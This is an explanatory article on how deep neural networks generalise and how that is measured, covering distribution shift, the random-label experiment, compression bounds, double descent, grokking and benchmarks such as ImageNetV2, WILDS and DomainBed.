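# How deep networks generalise beyond their training data, and how that is measured

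## What does it mean for a network to generalise, and what counts as out of distribution?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many layers, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a collection of examples. The network generalises to the extent that it also gives good answers on examples it was not trained on. Nearly every use of a network depends on this. For example, a hospital may train a network on scans from past patients whose diagnoses it knows, in order to detect tumours in new patients.

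A network trained on scans from one hospital may be used on new patients at the same hospital, scanned by the same machine, or on patients in another country. Good results at the same hospital are weak evidence about patients abroad, though people often cite them as conclusive. Distinguishing these claims requires a few definitions.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Each example is a pair, an input $x$ (the photograph) and a label $y$ (the right answer). The training set is the collection of $n$ pairs that the developers use to set the weights, and the test set is a separate collection that they keep back. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores how bad the network's prediction $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that its average is the error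 rate. (Training itself usually needs a smoother loss, because the weights have to improve by small steps.)

The average loss on the training set is the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Ordinary training tries to make this number small, hence its technical name, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). What the developers care about is the expected risk, the average loss over the whole probability distribution $P$ that the examples come from:

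$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(f(x), y)$$

The generalisation gap is the difference $R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f)$. (The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning subtracts in the other order, which only flips the sign.) A small gap does not by itself make a network good. A network with 20% error in training and 21% on new data has a gap of one percentage point, but it is much worse than a network with 1% and 6%, which has a gap of five points.

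We can't compute the expected risk exactly, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of all cat and dog photographs, so we estimate it with a test set. Dive into Deep Learning explains that the network is fixed before we test it, so measuring its error is just estimating an average. With 10,000 test images and a true error of 5%, the estimate will usually be within half a percentage point of the true error. Training error isn't a reliable estimate in the same way, because the weights depend on the examples used to measure it.

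The test set also stops being a fair measure of performance on new data once developers use it to choose between models. They usually avoid this by making those choices with a third set of data, the validation set. This separation is not always kept in practice. The textbook notes that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation accuracies and that it uses no true test set.

All of this assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every training and test example comes from the same distribution $P$. "Independent" means that drawing one example does not affect the draw of another, which fails for neighbouring frames of a video. *Deep Learning Generalization*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, lists other ways real data depart from this ideal. Researchers scraped the images of ImageNet,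 a large public collection of labelled photographs, in slightly different ways, and doctors choose which patients to test based on their symptoms.

A book on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the same-distribution assumption as a contract that deployment often breaks. Write $Q$ for the distribution that the network meets in use. Its expected risk there splits into three parts:

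$$R_Q(f) = \hat{R}(f) + \big(R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f)\big) + \big(R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big)$$

These are the training error, the generalisation gap and a term for the change of distribution. More training data from $P$ will typically shrink the gap, but it need not shrink the last term, which no test set from $P$ can measure.

### How a distribution can shift

Distribution shift is the difference between the training distribution $p$ and the test distribution $q$. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a label given the input and $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of an input given its label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the standard classification, which distinguishes types of shift by which factor changes between $p$ and $q$.

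In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes ($q(x) \neq p(x)$) but the right answer for each input does not ($q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$). The textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons, where the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

In label shift, the frequency of each label changes, $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. When influenza season arrives, more patients have influenza, but it produces the same symptoms as before. A diagnostic network trained on summer patients will tend to miss cases, because influenza was rare in its training data.

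Concept shift changes how labels depend on inputs, so that $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which is "soda" in some parts of the United States and "pop" in others. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) rates this as the hardest type of shift for any learning system, since no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, for example, the photographs would look the same as before, and only new labels could reveal the change.

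Some test inputs could never have appeared in training because they lie outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Dive into Deep Learning describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the frame, because the training set had no such pictures. This is a form of covariate shift that the usual correction cannot fix. That correction weights each training example by $q(x)/p(x)$, its probability in use divided by its probability in training, so that inputs common in use but rare in training count for more. Where $p(x)$ is zero, the weight would be infinite, and there is no training example to apply it to. The training data alone do not constrain the network's output on such inputs, so any success must come from how the network extends what it learnt from other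 inputs.

Real cases are messier than the formulas. The textbook describes a company its writers once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by using age, hormones or diet as shortcuts, which predict the disease in this data but not in a clinic.

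Descriptions such as "the data changed over time" or "the users are a different group" do not specify which factor of the distribution changed. University of Pennsylvania lecture notes on distribution shift treat time, environment and group as largely separate from the formal type of shift. For example, an influenza season and a new slang word both involve change over time, but the influenza season causes a label shift and the slang word causes a concept shift.

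### Out of which distribution?

Data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from one that differs in a stated way. The term "out of distribution" is therefore meaningful only relative to a specified reference distribution. For example, a photograph taken at night is OOD for a network trained only on daytime pictures.

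In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (2021), Lengyel, Garg and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on 10,000 daytime photographs of ten common kinds of object. It classified 80.39% of new daytime images correctly, but only 48.31% of night images. (*Similarity Min-Max* (2023) reports 53.32% for a ResNet-18 on the same night test, so the size of the drop depends on the training run.) Darkness alone does not explain the drop. For *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020), researchers trained separate networks on day and night pictures from wildlife cameras. The night network scored 98% on night images, while the day network scored 94% on day images, because the night backgrounds were more uniform and made the task easier.

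The choice of test distribution can also move a score when nothing about the network moves. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of day images and 70% of night images. Its accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of the two figures, an identity that *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) states in terms of risk. On a test set of 90% day and 10% night images, it scores

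$$0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 95.2\%$$

and on an even split it scores

$$0.5 \times 98\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 84\%$$

The score has fallen by 11.2 points, even though the classifier and the task are the same. Rankings can also change. A second classifier with 95% accuracy both by day and by night would score slightly lower than this one on the 90/10 mixture but much higher on the even one.

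A pooled score can hide progress in the same way. Lengyel and colleagues added a layer that makes the network less sensitive to light intensity. This raised night accuracy by eleven points, to 59.67%, and left day accuracy about the same, at 81.49%. On a 90/10 mixture of day and night images, the pooled score would rise by about two points.

The even split is out of distribution for a network trained on a 90/10 mixture, although every test image is of a familiar kind. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat each hospital, camera or region as a domain with its own fixed distribution, and the training and test sets as mixtures of domains with different weights. Domain generalisation means testing on domains absent from training, such as a new hospital. Subpopulation shift means testing on familiar domains in different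 proportions, and there Koh and colleagues typically judge a model by its performance on its worst domain. In their example of classifying land use from satellite images, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa.

The term "OOD" describes where data come from, so OOD data are not necessarily harder for a model. Koh and colleagues chose their ten datasets because performance dropped under the shift, but their appendix lists others where it did not, including one on recognising objects for self-driving cars in different locations.

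Researchers do not use the term "out of distribution" (OOD) consistently. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four kinds of data that go by the name and warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. The difference between OOD detection and OOD generalisation matters especially when reading results. Most work on detection takes OOD to mean inputs from classes the network never learnt, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), and the network succeeds by rejecting them, whereas in generalisation it has to give the right answer.

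Even specialists can be wrong about what the training distribution contains. RVL-CDIP is a widely used collection of scanned documents, sorted into categories such as "letter", "budget" and "resume". Several research groups used receipts and business cards as out-of-distribution tests for classifiers trained on it. An audit, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), found receipts in the "budget" category and business cards under "resume", so a classifier that labelled a receipt "budget" was correct. The collection's creators had never published definitions of their categories, so the later researchers had none to check against.

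### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Many current systems learn in stages. Pretraining is a first, broad stage, such as predicting the next word across a huge body of text, before any adaptation to a particular task. Fine-tuning is further training of the weights on data from a target task. A zero-shot test gives the model a task with no examples of it and no weight updates for it, while a few-shot test first supplies a handful of examples. If those examples sit in the model's input and the weights stay as they are, the process is in-context learning. (Lengyel and colleagues use "zero-shot" in another sense, for a network that saw no night images but trained on the same ten classes.)

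When a model is trained in several stages, the data from any stage could serve as the reference distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of language-processing research, therefore classifies studies by where the shift occurs, such as between pretraining and test or between fine-tuning and test. The review finds that researchers typically cannot test how a general-purpose model handles a new domain without further fine-tuning, because its pretraining text is so large and so loosely controlled. They may not know which domains are new to the model or whether its pretraining text included the test items (contamination).

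In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that reflects how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The i.i.d. assumption fails from the start, because what the agent sees next depends on what it has just done. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shifts as changes in the parts of the environment that generate experience: the starting state, the observations, the dynamics and the reward. In a video game, the agent might start in another room, see different colours, jump under weaker gravity or score points for something new.

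### The ladder of held-out units

Every test of generalisation keeps something out of training. What it keeps out, the held-out unit, decides what a good score can show.

| Held-out unit | What is new in the test | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Example | More photographs from the same source | The network learnt regularities of that source and did not merely memorise its training set |
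| Level | New layouts of a game the agent has practised | The policy works for the game, beyond the layouts it trained on |
| Domain | Another hospital, camera or country | What the network learnt survives a change in how and where the data arise |
| Task | A different job, such as translation after training on other language tasks | Earlier learning is of use for a new kind of problem |
| Game | A whole game with its own goals, controls and appearance | Something carries over between games, such as ways of seeing, exploring or planning |
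| Rule | A mechanism that no training environment contained | The agent can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves |

The order runs roughly from narrow claims to broad ones, but it does not rank difficulty, since a new level can be harder than a new game that closely copies an old one. The categories can also overlap. A new game may only recombine familiar rules, and an experimenter can add a new rule to a familiar game.

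The number of held-out units, such as hospitals, matters as much as their kind. The tumour dataset in WILDS has 455,954 images from five hospitals, and models are trained on some of the hospitals and tested on a different one. Tens of thousands of images from that hospital would give a very precise estimate of a model's accuracy there, but they would still be a sample of only one hospital for judging how well the model works at hospitals in general.

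What a test shows about generalisation also depends on how much the model may learn during it. An agent that plays an unseen game well at the first attempt is using what it learnt in earlier training. If it plays well only after a million practice steps, its score reflects both the earlier training and the practice, and separating their effects requires a comparison with an agent trained on the game from scratch.

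## Why do networks that can memorise their training data still do well on new data from the same source?

Deep networks usually do well on new examples from the same source, which are the mildest of these tests. An experiment published in 2016 showed that ordinary image networks can memorise their training data completely and still do well on new images. The traditional explanation therefore cannot be right for these networks. It held that a model generalises when it is too limited to memorise its training data, either because it has few adjustable weights or because something in the training restrains them.

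### The random-label experiment

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several standard networks on it, first with the true labels and then with every label replaced by a class picked at random. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. With random labels, a picture of a frog is as likely to be labelled "truck" as "frog", so no network trained on them can be expected to beat the 10% accuracy of guessing on new images.

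| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| | | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| | | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 1.21 million | True | 100% | 50.51% |
| | | Random | 99.34% | 10.61% |

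The Inception network's generalisation gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, although nobody had tuned its settings for the purpose. The researchers also corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks had evidently learned whatever real pattern remained and also memorised the wrong labels.

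Nothing that was the same in both runs can by itself explain why the gap is small with true labels. This rules out the number of weights, along with two classical measures of how flexible a family of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the family can fit under every possible labelling. Rademacher complexity is the family's average success at matching random labels, which is almost exactly what the experiment tested. For networks like these it is close to its maximum, so the bound based on it is too loose to be useful. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the networks could represent only a limited range of functions, the gap would be small for any labels. Random labels force high test error, so training error would have been high too, but it was not.

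Uniform stability fails as an explanation for a similar reason. It measures how much replacing one training example can change the result of training. It is a property of the training algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

Regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage overcomplicated fits, is only a partial explanation. Without random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. Removing regularisation on ImageNet lowered accuracy much more, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay, AlexNet failed to fit random labels, but Inception still fitted them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers help networks generalise but are not the fundamental reason they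 do.

### A bound that depends on the network found

None of this rules out an explanation that looks at the particular function training arrives at, which differs between true and random labels. The mathematics is short. Let $H$ be the set of functions that a network can compute. Weights in a computer take finitely many values, so $H$ is finite, though enormous. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and take one function $f$ chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its losses on the $n$ training examples are independent draws with mean $R_P(f)$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average is too low by $t$ or more:

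$$\Pr\big[R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f) \geq t\big] \leq e^{-2nt^2}$$

A trained network is not such a function, because training picked it for its low loss on these very examples. The way round this is to ask for a guarantee that covers every function in $H$ at once. The chance that at least one of them has a gap of $t$ or more is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, $|H|\,e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the finite-hypothesis bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $H$ satisfies

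$$R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f) \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images. A network with a million 32-bit weights occupies 32 million bits, so $|H| = 2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ and $\ln|H|$ is about 22.2 million. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 14.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway, so this bound does not restrict it.

The improvement comes from dividing up $\delta$ unequally. Before seeing the data, fix a code that gives each function a binary description, such that no description is the beginning of another. If $f$ has a description of $b(f)$ bits, allow it a failure probability of $2^{-b(f)}\delta$. These shares add up to no more than $\delta$, and the same steps as before lead to

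$$R_P(f) - \hat{R}(f) \leq \sqrt{\frac{b(f)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound no longer depends on the size of $H$. If the trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound is about 0.26, however many weights the network has. If that network also has no training error, then with 95% confidence it is wrong on at most about 26% of new images.

This version also distinguishes true labels from random ones. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces the list must contain all of them. So for nearly every such list, no code fixed in advance can describe the network in far fewer bits. At 166,000 bits the bound is about 1.07. A bound above 1 guarantees nothing, which is the right result for a network that has memorised random labels.

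Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that anyone can evaluate a bound like this by training a network, measuring its training loss and checking the size of the compressed file. He cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, which put the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights at no more than 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. This guarantee is loose, and it does not explain why training finds compressible networks.

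### Why training finds simple solutions

A model with two weights, which predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, illustrates part of the answer. Suppose its only training example has input $(1, 1)$ and answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, including $(1, 1)$ and $(10, -8)$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so if it starts from $(0, 0)$, it raises both equally and stops at $(1, 1)$. If the input then changes slightly to $(1.1, 0.9)$, the weights $(1, 1)$ still predict 2, but $(10, -8)$ predict 3.8.

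In any linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent starting from zero can only reach combinations of the training inputs. Among the solutions that fit every label, it therefore reaches the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), even though nothing in the training objective favours small weights. Zhang and colleagues showed that a model of this general type reached 1.2% test error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without regularisation. But they also found that preprocessing the images halved the error while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. A small norm is therefore at best a small part of the explanation, and the argument covers only linear models.

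Wilson doubts that the optimiser matters much. He cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full dataset, without the usual method's randomness, did nearly as well. In other experiments, researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training loss, and these networks generalised competitively. Random search is far too slow for practical use, but the results suggest that solutions that generalise well are common among those that fit the training data. Wilson argues that flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, take up most of the available space and tend to be more compressible. Their share grows as networks get larger, so a bigger network can compress to a smaller file after training. He says it is still an open question why this happens.

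### Double descent

On this account, adding weights should help even after a network can fit all its training data. Researchers used to expect test error to follow a U-shaped curve as models grew, falling as they became able to capture real patterns and then rising as they started to fit noise. Belkin and colleagues, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), showed that test error often falls again once a model grows past the size at which it can just fit all its training data. They called this pattern double descent.

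Test error peaks when the model has only just enough capacity to fit the training data. At that size there are very few ways to fit the data, and if some labels are wrong, the fitted function must bend sharply to match them. A larger model can fit the same points in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one.

Nakkiran and colleagues demonstrated double descent in modern deep networks in 2019. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains that extra training data can therefore make a model worse. More examples are harder to fit, so they can push a model that was large enough to be well past the peak in test error back to it. Double descent can also appear during training. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately falsified.

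Label noise makes double descent much stronger, and stopping training early weakens it, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers, possibly because ordinary training already includes precautions such as early stopping. Double descent is therefore more useful as evidence against the old U-shaped curve than as a guide to choosing the size of a network.

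### Grokking

A network can also memorise first and generalise much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on half of all the equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol that carried no information about its value. The network got almost all its training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out equations barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become near-perfect.

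The delay before the network generalised depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a related task on combining permutations, when 25–30% of the table was used for training, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data increased the median delay by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other changes to training. On some tasks, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network failed to generalise within the training budget even with 95% of the table.

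Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced grokking, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, to the size of the weights. Training loss is low for any weights above a certain size, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training data at once but generalise only after the weights have shrunk. By controlling weight size, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found it in linear regression, so it is not limited to deep networks. In Power and colleagues' experiments, the delay was long when the dataset was barely large enough to generalise from, and with more data the training and test curves stayed closer together.

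### Does deep learning need a new theory?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which such enormous networks count as simple. Wilson replies that compressed size is such a measure, that the relevant bounds are decades old, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". His main example is a polynomial with terms up to $x^{150}$ and a penalty that doubles with each higher power. It fits a simple curve to simple data but can also pass through every point of pure noise, the combination that seemed so strange in deep networks. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the results on partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. Opper and colleagues had described double descent by 1989.

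The two sides largely agree about the experiments. Wilson accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail, and he makes a good case that overfitting theory was never limited to them. They disagree about how much a compression bound explains. The bound implies that a network will generalise if it turns out to be compressible, but we have to train the network to find out whether it is.

Shuofeng Zhang (not the Zhang of the random-label experiment) and Louis raise a further problem in *Position* (2025). They computed a well-regarded bound from the PAC-Bayes family, which extends the compression argument to probability distributions over networks. The bound was nearly identical for MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, although these datasets differed greatly in how difficult they were for the networks. They also argue that the tightest compression bounds fail tests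 of this kind. A different bound, based on the probability that random weights would fit the training data, ranked the three datasets correctly. But it ignores how training shapes a network's internal features, and Wilson himself lists the learning of such features among the things that set deep networks apart. The old theory can therefore accommodate the surprising results but does not yet predict them.

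### Can measurements on a trained network predict the gap?

A more practical approach is to look for any measurable quantity that rises and falls with the generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven settings such as depth and learning rate. They then scored 40 candidate measures on how well each ranked the networks by gap, from −1 (exactly backwards) to 1 (perfect).

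Such rankings can mislead. A measure based only on a network's depth would have scored 0.362, but its score dropped to 0.11 when Jiang and colleagues compared only networks that differed in a single setting and averaged over the settings. Many measures based on the size of the weights were negatively related to the gap, the opposite of what theory suggested. Measures of sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall.

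Later work cast doubt on even these results. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. Zhang and Louis studied the path norm, which adds up the strength of all routes through a network. With one optimiser and small training sets, reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from around 0.1 to 100,000 or more, while test error barely changed.

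In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of convolutional network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted and perturbed versions of the images. The usefulness of a generalisation measure depended on the test. Sharpness was fairly informative on both ordinary and altered images, while some measures that revealed little about the gap between training and test performance on ordinary images became informative on altered ones. Measures of calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy) had an average ranking score of 0.355 on corrupted images for one architecture, but only 0.044 and 0.092 for the other two. For the first architecture, many measures did little better than chance when the networks differed in learning rate.

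They also used each measure to try to choose the network whose accuracy dropped least between training images and altered images, scoring the best possible choice as 0 and the worst as 1. The leading sharpness measure averaged 0.132 and random choice 0.394. Accuracy on held-out ordinary images scored 0.178, and its uncertainty range overlaps with that of the sharpness measure, so it is unclear whether sharpness is worth measuring for this purpose. A small drop also doesn't guarantee good performance, since a network can do poorly on both training and altered images.

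### Why the guarantees stop at the training distribution

The bounds derived above all rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the likely gap between the average of some draws and the mean of the distribution they came from. Training examples come from $P$, so we can use their average loss to bound $R_P(f)$. If the network is then used on data from a different distribution $Q$, the inequality places no limit on $R_Q(f)$, because the training examples were not drawn from $Q$.

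The bound limits only the generalisation gap, not the separate term for the change from $P$ to $Q$, so compressing the network further does not help with that change. In the blood-test example, a classifier that uses only age has a very short description. The bound would therefore certify it, correctly, for new samples from the same patients and students, even though the classifier would be useless in a clinic.

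## How is accuracy on changed data measured, and does accuracy on familiar data predict it?

When a network moves from its training distribution $P$ to another distribution $Q$, theory puts only weak limits on how much its accuracy can change. The classical limit is

$$|\mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f)| \leq d(P, Q)$$

where $d$ can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of examples. Photographs and pencil sketches hardly overlap, so the distance between them is close to 1, and the inequality then allows almost any change. Researchers therefore measure the change directly, by testing networks on labelled examples from $Q$. There are five common designs.

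| Design | Example | Held-out unit | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected test set | ImageNetV2 | New images, gathered by the original procedure | Classes, source of images, instructions to labellers |
| Synthetic corruption | ImageNet-C | Types of image damage, such as blur | The underlying photographs and their labels |
| Natural shift | WILDS | Real hospitals, cameras or years | The task |
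| One domain left out | DomainBed | One style or source of images out of several | The classes |
| New classes | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | Whole classes | The network's internal features |

### Re-collecting a test set

By 2019 researchers had been tuning networks on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so high scores might have reflected familiarity with those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set, ImageNetV2, following the original process as closely as they could. They collected candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original set, that had been uploaded at around the same time as the original images. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency.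 The researchers sampled ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The network with the best original score went from 82.9% to 72.2%. A similar exercise for CIFAR-10 produced drops of 3 to 15 points.

Let $S$ be the old test set, drawn from $P$, and $S'$ the new one, drawn from $Q$. The rise in measured error has three parts:

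$$\hat{R}_{S'} - \hat{R}_{S} = \big(R_P - \hat{R}_S\big) + \big(R_Q - R_P\big) + \big(\hat{R}_{S'} - R_Q\big)$$

Accuracy can fall on a new test set because of tuning on the old one, a change of distribution or random sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error is unlikely to exceed one point. If tuning were the cause, the most recent networks should have gained the least on the new images, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues instead found that new accuracy on ImageNet was about 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. For CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69. The networks' ranking barely changed. The change of distribution is therefore the most likely cause, although the result does not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy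 by the same amount.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* also shows that scores depend on how test images are picked from the same pool. On the images that workers had most often selected as showing the labelled class, average accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher than on the original test. On images chosen to match the original test's selection frequencies, it was 11.8 points lower. All the images in both sets had correct labels.

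Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching step. Each image's selection frequency was noisy because it came from only about ten workers. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out unclear pictures, while the new Flickr pool still contained many. Among images that eight out of ten workers had picked, those from Flickr were therefore more likely than those from ImageNet to be unclear pictures that had scored high by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

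ImageNetV2 is therefore a slightly harder test than its makers intended, and the original drop overstates how badly networks cope with new images of the same difficulty. But networks seem more sensitive than people to such differences. In a small experiment by Recht and colleagues, the new CIFAR-10 images did not noticeably lower average human accuracy.

### Corruptions, natural shifts, new domains and new classes

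ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 types of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet's test photographs. Each type comes at five strengths, making 75 altered versions of the test. Since the undamaged photographs are also available, researchers can attribute any drop in accuracy to the damage. But the score measures performance on unfamiliar damage only if the training images did not contain the same kinds of damage.

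*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. It found that robustness to synthetic shifts, such as artificially damaged images, at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones, such as a new collection of photographs or small changes between video frames.

WILDS, a benchmark by Koh and colleagues, measures accuracy under natural shifts in the data. In its satellite task, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the accuracy in the region where the model does worst. In its wildlife task, the test pictures come from cameras that supplied no training images. Such tests are closer to real use than ImageNet-C, but the cause of a drop in accuracy is harder to isolate, because a new camera changes the angle, lighting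 and background at once.

How researchers select natural images can also affect the result. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while networks only somewhat more accurate scored much higher. The way the test set was filtered at least partly explains this jump.

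DomainBed tests domain generalisation by leaving out one domain at a time. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes it as a common test-bed of seven image datasets, on which carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation (ERM) can match or beat many specialised methods. One of the datasets, PACS, contains seven classes of object in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth, and can repeat this until they have tested on every style.

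The test furthest from the training data in this group uses classes that the network never learnt. The network's output layer has no category for them, so researchers keep the rest of the network fixed and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal features. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, 2026) trained networks on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and used probes to test them on datasets with different classes, such as CIFAR-100. The probe learns from labelled examples of the new classes, so its accuracy measures how useful the existing features are, not whether the network can recognise the classes unaided.

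Networks with nearly identical in-distribution accuracy performed very differently in this test. Chou and colleagues then compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but for some architectures the older set transferred better to new classes. A low effective dimension, which roughly means that the network represents the images of a class with little variety, was a better sign of poor transfer than low ImageNet accuracy.

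### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line pattern that Recht and colleagues found extends well beyond re-collected test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on the same distribution and plotted each one's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, including deep networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours. On many shifts the points fell close to a single line.

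The line is straightest after a change of scale. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Its inverse, the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a straight line never predicts an accuracy outside that range. Accuracy on the line is the pattern

$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)\big) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big) + b$$

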